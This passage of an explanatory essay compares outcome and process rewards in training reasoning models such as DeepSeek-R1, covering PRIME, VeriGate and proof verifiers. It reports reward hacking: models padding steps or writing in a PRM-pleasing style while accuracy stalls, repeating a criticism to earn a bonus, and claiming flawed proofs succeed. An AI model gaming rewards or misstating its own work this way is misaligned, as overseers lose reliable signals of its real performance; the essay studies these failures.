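| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's share covers 512 processors running for about 198 hours. The total leaves out the base model, which cost more and which the method needs to work. It also leaves out staff, the experiments on smaller models, and the people who edited examples for R1.

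Judging by the one published labelling record from OpenAI's study, people spent about 5,800 hours labelling its 75,000 solutions step by step. At an assumed $50 an hour, that comes to $290,000, almost the same as DeepSeek's whole bill. A company that can afford a 671-billion-parameter base model can afford that once, but labelling R1's reasoning in the same way would cost far more. OpenAI's labellers rated about 11 steps per solution. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, or about 175 steps if each took 50 tokens. Old labels would also stop matching the model's reasoning as it changed during training.

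### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

DeepSeek had already used process rewards successfully. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores each step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end after it. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this did better than GRPO with one learned score per solution. DeepSeek labelled the steps by Math-Shepherd's method, so the PRM was trained to predict success without human judgements of validity.

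A year later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a learned reward model for either steps or whole solutions. Its stated reasons were that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining one takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek supervised outcomes because fixed rules can check them in mathematics and code, while no equally easy rule exists for checking steps. These reasons would not count against supervising steps in a field where each step could be checked automatically.

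The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also has a section on unsuccessful attempts, which the revised version keeps in its supplement. It gives three difficulties with PRMs:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels made by models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up costs computation and complicates the work.

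DeepSeek concluded that a process reward model (PRM) is good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that its advantages in large-scale training "are limited compared to the additional computational overhead it introduces".

The difficulty of defining steps is the easiest to get around, at least when predicting whether a solution will succeed. OmegaPRM had already divided solutions by length, whether or not the pieces made sense as steps. Judging validity is harder, because R1's reasoning includes guesses, abandoned approaches and revisions, and a false statement that the model later corrects may be a useful part of the work.

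The ProcessBench results support DeepSeek's view of the quality of machine-made labels, and human labels also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, OpenAI's carefully collected dataset, are incorrect.

Reward hacking is the most serious of these objections and has the least published evidence about PRMs. In the step-scoring version of GRPO, if every step of a solution scores half a standard deviation above average, the first token of a five-step solution gets 2.5 and the first token of a ten-step solution gets 5. A model could therefore raise its reward by writing more steps that the PRM scores highly. But DeepSeek published no example of a PRM failing in this way and no accuracy figures from its attempts to use PRMs. The hacking it did document involved a reward model that scored responses for helpfulness. As training went on, that reward rose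 while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This is a reason to distrust learned reward models in general. *DeepSeekMath* had already found that repeatedly retraining one improved results, which suggests that they become less reliable as training continues. Neither finding shows that scoring steps is worse than scoring whole responses.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, in which a program explores many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched for answers using a value model that estimated how promising each partial solution was, and trained both models on the results. DeepSeek hoped to improve the models by repeating this cycle, but two problems prevented this. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could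 try from each point, the model could get stuck in poor solutions. A fine-grained value model was also hard to train. Search with a value model trained in advance could still help a finished model answer questions.

The value model in the search, the critic in PPO and a PRM trained on rollouts all predict a result from partial work. DeepSeek had trouble with each of them. It attributed the critic's problems to the model repeatedly revising earlier steps during long reasoning, which would affect the other two as well. These failures are therefore good evidence that such predictions are hard to use at scale, but weaker evidence about the practice safety researchers had in mind, where someone approves or rejects a step based on the step itself. DeepSeek set that practice aside as too expensive and did not report testing it. It also wrote that its failures do "not imply that these approaches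 are incapable of developing effective reasoning models".

### Paying for reasoning that people can read

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read. The model mixed languages within a response, omitted formatting that helps readers find the answer, and gave only the final result in its closing summary. No part of the reward depended on readability, so training did not favor it.

For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first trained it to imitate a few thousand readable examples. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model used these rewrites as a guide for producing more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning on checked answers, had it imitate about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. In that last round, it used learned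 reward models to score responses to general requests, which it had no rule to check, for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, not the reasoning.

DeepSeek chose the human style for a reason that has little to do with accuracy: users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's first-person thoughts. It admits that this may lead them to trust the model more than they should. The examples written in this style made R1 use "I" more often than R1-Zero does, so the tone of R1's reasoning is poor evidence of how it reaches an answer.

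To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a second reward to the accuracy reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This is feedback on the chain of thought, but it concerns only the language of the text, and a program can calculate it with little compute.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the extra reward by training a model with it and without it. The language of the reasoning stayed consistent with the reward and became steadily less consistent without it. Performance on mathematics was about the same in both cases, and performance on coding was slightly lower with the reward. This is a rare direct measurement of an alignment tax, since both models were trained on the same task and only one had to keep its reasoning readable.

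The result is still limited evidence, because DeepSeek ran the test on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1's style of reasoning, not on R1 itself. A model that already reasons readably may lose less performance by continuing to do so. Keeping the chain of thought in a single language also meets only a small part of what a safety team needs, since fluent English reasoning can contain false steps or leave out something important.

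The full models' scores suggest that teaching a model human habits of reasoning might sometimes reduce its performance more. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of what people would write. But R1 also had extra training on general requests and safety, either of which could have lowered these scores, and it did much better than R1-Zero at programming.

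### What other developers disclose

R1 matched the scores of o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. On AIME 2024, R1 got 79.8% and the December version of o1 got 79.2%. OpenAI credited o1's results to large-scale reinforcement learning but did not say what the training rewarded. Many people have assumed that o1 owed its results to process supervision, because OpenAI had published its case for PRMs sixteen months before o1's release. R1 shows that a model can reach such scores with no reward for valid steps, so process supervision isn't needed to explain o1's results, though OpenAI may still have used it.

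In the same month as R1, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also reported strong results from reinforcement learning without PRMs or tree search, for its model Kimi k1.5. Because correct mathematical answers can be written in many forms, it used a learned grader to compare each final answer with a reference. DeepSeek used a language model in a similar way when it collected examples for R1. Two companies reaching the same design independently is better evidence than one, but both chose what was practical for them, and neither tried to measure the value of step labels.

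R1 was not a controlled comparison of process and outcome supervision. Finding the cost of process supervision would require training the same base model on the same questions with the same total computation, once with rewards for answers and once with rewards for steps, and counting the computation spent on making step labels. DeepSeek's published results include no such pair of runs at R1's scale. Between *DeepSeekMath* and R1-Zero, DeepSeek changed the kind of reward, but also the base model, the questions, the amount of training and the maximum length of an attempt, which rose from 1,024 tokens to many thousands. The 2024 comparison, which favoured step scores, was better controlled, but it used a small model and compared a PRM with a learned score for whole solutions. It did not compare a PRM with the plain answer check that R1-Zero used, as later studies such as *GRPO-VPS* (2026) do.

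Test scores from the leading models of 2026 can't be used to settle the question either, because developers don't describe their rewards in enough detail to separate the effect of one reward from another. A higher score may come from a better base model, more computation, new questions, longer reasoning or step rewards, and a company may use several of these at once. For example, R1's Codeforces rating is 585 points above R1-Zero's, although both started from the same base model and learned from checked answers. If DeepSeek had published only R1's rating, outsiders might have credited all of it to outcome rewards and missed the contribution of reasoning that people had edited by hand.

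## Adding step rewards to reinforcement learning after DeepSeek-R1

Since February 2025, several groups have each trained the same small model on the same questions with and without step rewards, a comparison DeepSeek did not publish. Step rewards usually raised final-answer accuracy by a few percentage points. In several experiments they lowered it, most of all when a learned step score replaced the answer check.

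### PRIME: step rewards from answer checks

DeepSeek objected to PRMs partly because they need constant retraining as the model they score changes, which would require a steady supply of new step labels. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that avoids the need for these labels by deriving a reward for every token from the answer checks that training already performs.

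PRIME uses two copies of one language model. The reference copy stays fixed, while the other copy, the reward model, learns from every batch of attempts. An attempt's score is

score = β × log( probability under the reward model / probability under the reference )

After a program has checked the answers, training raises this score for attempts that ended correctly and lowers it for the rest. The reward model therefore drifts towards writing solutions with right answers. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits the score into a sum with one term per token:

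token reward = β × log( token's probability under the reward model / its probability under the reference )

Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reward model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.05 × ln 3, or about +0.055. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is −0.055. Nobody has to label a step or decide where one begins. The underlying proof comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which also reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to such a model brought no improvement.

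The policy then learns from the sum of two signals. The first compares the attempt's answer with those of the other attempts at the same problem. The second adds up the token rewards from the current token to the end, after subtracting the group average. At the start the two copies are identical, so every token reward is zero and the policy learns from answers alone.

PRIME spreads outcome supervision across tokens but does not supervise the process in the sense that safety researchers intend. The token rewards add up to the reward model's estimate that the answer is right. As with rollout labels, a wrong step would earn a positive reward if attempts containing it kept reaching the right answer. Cui and colleagues compare the token rewards to potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. By that comparison, PRIME adds no incentive for valid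 steps beyond the one the outcome reward already provides.

### What PRIME gained

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Qwen that had first been trained to imitate 230,000 worked examples. This model averaged 28.8% on seven tests of mathematics and programming. After 240 steps of reinforcement learning, the average was 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. On the 500 MATH problems, the model scored 73.2% with outcome rewards alone and 78.2% with PRIME. On AIME 2024, both versions scored 20.0%.

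PRIME's gain depended on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its 4.1-point lead came with an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. With GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, PRIME raised average accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.8%, and accuracy fell on two of the seven tests. With PPO, it raised the average from 35.8% to 39.4%.

PRIME also saved computation overall. Each training step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531) because the reward model had to be trained too. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training accuracy, so the total time was about half (0.40 × 1.28 = 0.51). Estimating the value of each reasoning step by sampling extra completions takes far longer. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with VinePPO, which works this way, on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached a final accuracy of 18.4%,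 while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

They also tested DeepSeek's concern about reward models becoming outdated. They trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then froze it. At first it distinguished right attempts from wrong ones well, but its accuracy fell throughout the reinforcement learning, while reward models that were continually updated on the policy's latest attempts became more accurate. A frozen PRM may therefore become unreliable during training even if it is accurate at the start.

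### Matching numbers against a worked solution

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reported a much larger gain than PRIME's, on a much smaller model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K's grade-school problems, using GRPO with five attempts per problem.

Their step reward needed no learned judge. A program compared each calculation in the model's solution with the calculations in GSM8K's human-written solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. Solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the human one incurred a penalty. Mixed rewards combined this share with the usual reward for a correct answer:

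reward = λ × (share of matching steps) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% |
| 0 (answers only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% |

Step rewards alone beat answer rewards alone by ten points, or about 130 problems, but Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, with a single random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Giving the steps a tenth of the weight produced a score of 49.30%, which was 4.5 points worse than giving them none, although larger weights helped. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted at this setting, but it is odd that they did not also conflict at equal weights. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the dip, and if so, the ten-point lead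 could be partly chance too. Still, the score rose steadily as the weight on step rewards increased from 0.1 to 1, which makes a real effect more likely than not.

The untrained score is also an awkward baseline, because the researchers had the model answer without writing any steps. Some of the improvement in every trained version may come simply from writing the steps out.

The larger problem is that the step-trained model's reasoning got worse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which credits step rewards with more valid reasoning. Only the mixture with λ = 0.9 produced a larger share of sound solutions than the untrained model, at 60%. The step-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the human ones, by 6.5 steps on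 average against 3.6, and often repeated themselves or contradicted earlier lines. With only 45 questions, some of the differences in soundness amount to a few solutions, but the drop from 25 sound solutions to 10 is hard to dismiss.

The scoring rule is a likely reason. The share of matching numbers rises when a model repeats a matching calculation, and it does not depend on whether one line follows from another. In the greengrocer's problem, "2 + 2 = 4 bags" would probably pass, since a human solution would also arrive at 4 bags. A valid solution by another route could fail. This dense feedback helped a very small model find right answers, but did not teach it to reason soundly.

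### VeriGate: step scores only where every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often GRPO gets no signal because every attempt at a problem fails. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and still did on 39.9% after one pass through the training data. On a harder set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

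If some attempts at a problem are right and some wrong, VeriGate trains as in ordinary GRPO. It uses a PRM only when all eight attempts are wrong. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM then scores every step, and each step's reward is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. VeriGate normalizes these rewards by subtracting their average over all steps in the group and dividing by the standard deviation.

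Suppose two failed attempts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, 0.3, 0.1. The accumulated credits are 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 1.3, 0.4, 0.1, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.65. After normalisation they become

first attempt: +1.68, +0.28, −0.95

second attempt: +0.75, −0.64, −1.11

The opening steps had the same score, but the first attempt's opening gets more than twice the credit because a better step followed it. This helps when a good opening looks unremarkable by itself. It also means that an early step's credit depends on later steps, which Farquhar and colleagues' strict version of process supervision rules out.

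Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains, which look large when the starting score is low. The 7-billion model's AIME score rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, a 50% relative gain from solving one more problem out of 30. Averaging the six test scores directly gives 27.8% against 24.8% for the smaller model and 43.6% against 42.0% for the larger. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from the AMC competition problems. Its lead over a corrected version of GRPO, which also used only answers, was 1.2 points.

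Most of the improvement seems to come from the gate. Removing it and using step scores on every problem lowered the smaller model's average to 21.7%, below plain GRPO. Keeping the gate but multiplying the PRM's step scores into one number per attempt gave an average of 26.7%, close to the full method. Adding the answer reward to the step scores on every problem, with various weights, gave no consistent improvement.

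### A model that learned to please the PRM

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from a version without the answer check. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the PRM's step scores together, as OpenAI did to choose among solutions, and used the product as the entire reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO, and 14.2% of the MATH test problems, compared with 39.8%.

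During training on a set of hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. The model had learned to write solutions that looked like the ones the PRM scores highly. Wrong solutions with high PRM scores tended to be longer, with more steps, and they shared certain stylistic words. One, for a geometry question about nested circles and squares, had neatly numbered steps but gave the wrong ratio.

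A different judge gave a very different verdict. Agrawal and colleagues had the Math-Shepherd PRM score the same kind of solutions:

| Training | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd's PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score as the whole reward | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first row shows the pattern of reward hacking, a high score from the judge that set the reward and a very low score from a judge that did not. Agrawal and colleagues also take the second row as a sign that VeriGate improved reasoning, but that inference is weaker because both models solved almost none of these problems and Math-Shepherd's PRM is poor at finding wrong steps.

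Exploitation was less severe in some settings. With 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the PRM score alone averaged only about one point lower than with GRPO. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in those runs, which may have limited how far the model could drift. When they trained the smaller model only on MATH problems it had been failing completely, answer rewards were almost always zero. The PRM score, though unreliable, gave an average of 23.4% as the sole reward, against 14.9% for answer rewards.

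According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the usual practice of summing future step rewards amplifies the PRM's mistakes and lets a model exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. A method called PURE addresses this by using the minimum future step reward instead of the sum, so extra high-scoring steps don't increase the result.

VeriGate still sums the step scores. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages do not change if a new writing style raises every accumulated credit in a group by the same amount. But the proof does not cover a style that raises each step score by 0.1, because this adds 1.0 to the first step's accumulated credit in a ten-step attempt and only 0.5 in a five-step one. Padding an attempt with extra steps could therefore still be rewarded. The gate limits the damage by not using the PRM on any problem that the model sometimes solves.

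### Steps that break a solution and steps that repair it

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes a PRM that allows for mistakes the model later corrects. For each step it predicts the probability that the step breaks a valid solution (α) and the probability that it repairs a broken one (β). If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, then afterwards

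new p = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

In one of the paper's examples, a model simplifies 7/√75. After three steps p is 0.987. The fourth proposes to cancel a common factor of 7 that isn't there, with α = 0.600 and β = 0.358:

0.987 × 0.400 + 0.013 × 0.358 = 0.399

The fifth step goes back to simplifying √75, with α = 0.018 and β = 0.682:

0.399 × 0.982 + 0.601 × 0.682 = 0.802

By the end, p is 0.999 and the answer is correct. Under OpenAI's product rule, the bad fourth step would have permanently lowered the score for the whole solution.

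The chain of probabilities also lets human step labels and answer labels train the same PRM. The step labels, from a fifth of OpenAI's PRM800K, set p at the steps they cover. The answer labels set p only at the last step, and training carries that information back through the earlier breaks and repairs. The PRM's scores are closer than PRIME's to measuring whether steps are valid, because people judged some of the steps.

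The researchers used the PRM to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 problems, with VeriGate's gate but without accumulating later scores. They repeated the procedure with several other PRMs. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Step rewards for problems where every attempt failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.2% |
| None (GRPO on answers) | 63.0% |
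| PRM trained only on human step labels | 59.0% |
| PRM that predicts the first unrecoverable error | 61.1% |
| PRM with machine-guessed step labels | 61.8% |
| PRM trained only on answer labels | 62.9% |
| PRM with human step labels and final-answer labels | 63.1% |
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 63.3% |
| Reasoning state propagation | 65.4% |

Four of the seven PRMs did worse than no PRM, even though the gate limited them to problems that were otherwise yielding nothing. The PRM trained only on human judgements of steps, which was closest to process supervision as Uesato and Lightman's teams practised it, left the model slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. It was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K, whose labels stop at the first error in solutions by a 2023 model, so this is a test of old labels as much as of process supervision.

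Reasoning state propagation averaged 2.4 points more than GRPO across the six tests, and the whole gain comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five tests, GRPO averaged 70.9% and reasoning state propagation 70.7%. AIME is the hardest of the six, and all eight attempts should fail most often there, so a gain on it fits the method's purpose. But AIME has only 30 problems, and the paper's table gives no range across repeated runs.

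### Far below the scale of R1

| Experiment | Parameters | Source of step rewards | Answer rewards only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 7 billion | answer checks | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 billion | numbers in human solutions | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| VeriGate | 1.5 billion | Qwen's PRM | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| VeriGate | 7 billion | Qwen's PRM | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning state propagation | 4 billion | human step labels and answer labels | 63.0% | 65.4% |

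The experiments used different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. None shows a gain at large scale. The largest model with an answers-only control had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1-Zero's 671 billion. Cui and colleagues also applied PRIME to a 32-billion-parameter model, but they compared it with Qwen's conventionally trained model of the same size rather than with one trained on outcome rewards. Its improvement levelled off after about 50 training steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for thousands. They tentatively attribute the plateau to the model's responses becoming less varied.

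The step-reward experiments also used much less computation than DeepSeek's. PRIME's longest reported main run, 592 steps on eight processors, comes to about 900 processor hours, less than 1% of the 101,000 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Palandye and colleagues used a single processor. The attempts were also shorter. VeriGate's smaller model was limited to 512 tokens per attempt and the model in the reasoning state propagation experiment to 4,096, whereas R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens on 2024 contest problems.

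Scale could make step rewards more or less useful. Longer reasoning makes credit harder to assign, which should make step rewards more useful. But DeepSeek found that its models with 7 and 16 billion parameters gained little from answer rewards, so the small-model studies may be comparing step rewards with answer rewards at the sizes where answer rewards work worst. VeriGate's gain fell from 3.0 points to 1.6 between its two model sizes, but two sizes trained under different settings can't establish a trend.

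The closest test of step rewards on a model that already reasons at length used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. Cui and colleagues added PRIME to DeepScaleR, a published recipe that uses answer rewards, but stopped partway through its first stage because they lacked computing resources. PRIME raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 32.1% in about 450 processor hours. The original recipe reached 33.9% by the end of that stage, in roughly 600 hours on a different type of processor.

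These gains are also all in mathematics, or in mathematics and programming for PRIME, where programs can check the answers. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that a PRM with step labels only for mathematics beat an ORM at choosing answers to MATH problems, but not consistently on science questions or programming. A PRM with 9 billion parameters did better than the ORM on programming but worse on science, while one with 32 billion did better on science but worse on programming. The researchers therefore used only outcome reward models to train their policies.

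## Mathematical proofs, where a correct answer is not enough

All the experiments with step rewards used questions with an answer key, so a program could always check the final answer. Proof problems have no such key. One problem in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest high-school students, describes a triangle and a circle and asks for a proof that a point C is the midpoint of a segment XY. Because the problem supplies this conclusion, every attempt ends with it, whether or not the argument is sound.

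A program that compared only the last lines of proofs would give every attempt the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from GRPO. DeepSeek left proof problems of this kind out of R1-Zero's training.

Some olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, but the answer can be the easy part. Problem 5 in the same contest takes the binomial coefficients for n (the numbers in one row of Pascal's triangle), raises each to the power k, adds them up and divides by n + 1. It asks for which k the result is a whole number for every n. When n = 2, the result is

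(1 + 2ᵏ + 1) / 3

which is a whole number only when k is even. A solver who tries this one case can guess the correct answer, "all even k", within a minute. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and an answer check ignores that part.

Someone has to read a proof to grade it. For Problem 1, which concerns the digits of large powers, one group of graders gave 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting that formula in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for completing the proof correctly.

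### Olympiad proofs under human graders

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six USAMO problems to 11 reasoning models, four times each. The four graders had all competed for their national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each solution without seeing the model's private reasoning. The maximum score was 42. The researchers also had language models grade the same solutions, using the marking scheme and a correct solution for reference.

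| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original R1 answered about 80% of the AIME 2024 questions correctly but earned only 2 of 42 points on the USAMO. Part of the drop is due to difficulty, since students qualify for the USAMO by doing well in contests like the AIME. But the graders found that flawed logic was the most common failure. Models skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, and they assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold. Problem 5 shows that this habit does no harm when only the answer counts.

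Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

Petrov and colleagues found that many models boxed an answer even when the problem called only for a proof. They attributed this to training on final answers, in which developers tell models to put the answer in a box so that a program can find it. On Problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, then mistakenly boxed the number 2. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare these models with otherwise identical ones trained without boxed answers.

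The higher scores in the table warrant some caution, because of the four models that scored above 5%, only Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the problems became public.

The automatic grades would have made a poor training reward. The o3-mini grader gave o3-mini's solutions 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9, and its scores for the best and worst models in the table were within about two points of each other. The o4-mini grader came closer to the human scores but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models. Human grading was accurate but slow. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of training on olympiad proofs in June 2025, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". A month later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad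 (IMO), with three former medallists grading the proofs. It disclosed little about how it had trained the model.

### How often a right answer hides a wrong argument

The risk of rewarding bad reasoning depends on how easily bad reasoning can reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share q of questions and gets all of those right. On the rest, it picks at random among m equally likely answers. The share of its right answers that rest on unsound reasoning is then

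((1 − q) / m) / (q + (1 − q) / m)

With q = 0.6, the formula gives these figures:

| Kind of question | Possible answers (m) | Right answers with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (a whole number from 0 to 999) | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| Multiple choice with four options | 4 | 14% |
| Choice between two responses | 2 | 25% |
| Proof of a given statement | 1 | 40% |

A proof is the extreme case, because every attempt reaches the "answer" and an answer check catches no bad reasoning at all.

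In January 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often models reached right answers with flawed reasoning on two tasks (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*). For the first, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to 500 MATH problems with reference solutions. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tested. For the second, they asked models to criticise two responses and choose the better one, then compared the criticisms with ones people had written. Among correct choices, the criticism was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task. The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to the number of possible answers, which is only two in the second.

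The MATH result seems to conflict with ProcessBench, where people found a wrong step in 18.8% of MATH solutions with correct final answers. ProcessBench used older and mostly weaker models, and its annotators may have caught errors that Gemini missed. MATH is also easy for recent models, so they make fewer mistakes of any kind on it. The physics study mentioned earlier found that the problem persists on harder questions, even in 2026 models. Mistakes are also less random than the formula assumes, since a bad argument such as testing only n = 2 can reliably lead to the right answer.

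Feedback on the reasoning can improve results when there are only two possible answers. The Alibaba team gave a bonus to correct choices whose criticism matched the human one. This worked better than rewarding the choice alone for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the method required human criticisms of more than 36,000 examples. The bonus also led to reward hacking late in training, when a model learned to repeat the same criticism, which raised the bonus while its choices got worse. The researchers then instructed the language model that scored the criticisms to check for repetition first.

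### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a judge for proofs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only checkable answers, but changed its approach for proofs ten months later. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argued that final-answer rewards were insufficient because a model can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky errors, and because many theorem-proving tasks have no final answer. They also found that models trained on final answers were poor at checking proofs and often accepted ones with obvious flaws, so such models can't supply their own rewards.

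They therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write and revise solutions, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning from the reward

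format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where the format term is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If an expert gives a proof 0, a verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, one that gives 0.5 earns half, and one that gives 1 earns nothing.

This reward has the same weakness that DeepSeek wanted to remove from proof writing. It checks only the verifier's final score, which has three possible values, so a verifier can be rewarded for correctly failing a bad proof even if it cites an error that isn't there.

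To keep the verifier from inventing faults to support a right score, the researchers had experts grade its written analyses and trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, then grades the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward is multiplied by this grade, so a right score backed by an invented fault earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The researchers measured this gain with the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier, so the true gain may be smaller.

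A meta-verifier could also be wrong, and DeepSeek did not train another model to check it. But its job is to confirm faults that have already been stated, which Shao and colleagues observe is easier than finding them and takes less training data for language models to learn.

### Paying the prover to admit faults

The verifier's score then became the reward for training the prover, the model that writes proofs. At first the prover had the same habit that Petrov and colleagues had seen. When DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to

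format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment term is

(1 − |prover's own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the prover's analysis

with the quality also judged by the meta-verification procedure. The table shows the reward when the analysis gets the highest quality grade.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
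|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that rates a worthless proof as perfect gets no reward, while one that reports the proof's faults gets 0.24. Fixing the faults earns far more, so the best strategy is to find and fix them before finishing. The reward still depends on the verifier's score, so a prover gets full marks for rating a flawed proof as perfect if the verifier scores that proof as 1.

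As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training labels. DeepSeek got them by running the verifier many times on each proof. Suppose a single reading notices a subtle error 5% of the time. If readings are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 notices it is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

Repeated reading also multiplies false alarms. If each reading wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time, 73% of sound proofs will get at least one objection in 64 readings. The researchers therefore ran several meta-verifications on each objection and kept it only if a majority confirmed it. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed analyses agreed on that score, and a 1 if no objection was confirmed. The researchers discarded the other proofs or sent them to experts.

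In the last two training rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, more readings won't find an error that the verifier cannot detect, so a prover could still learn to exploit a shared blind spot.

### What the trained prover achieved

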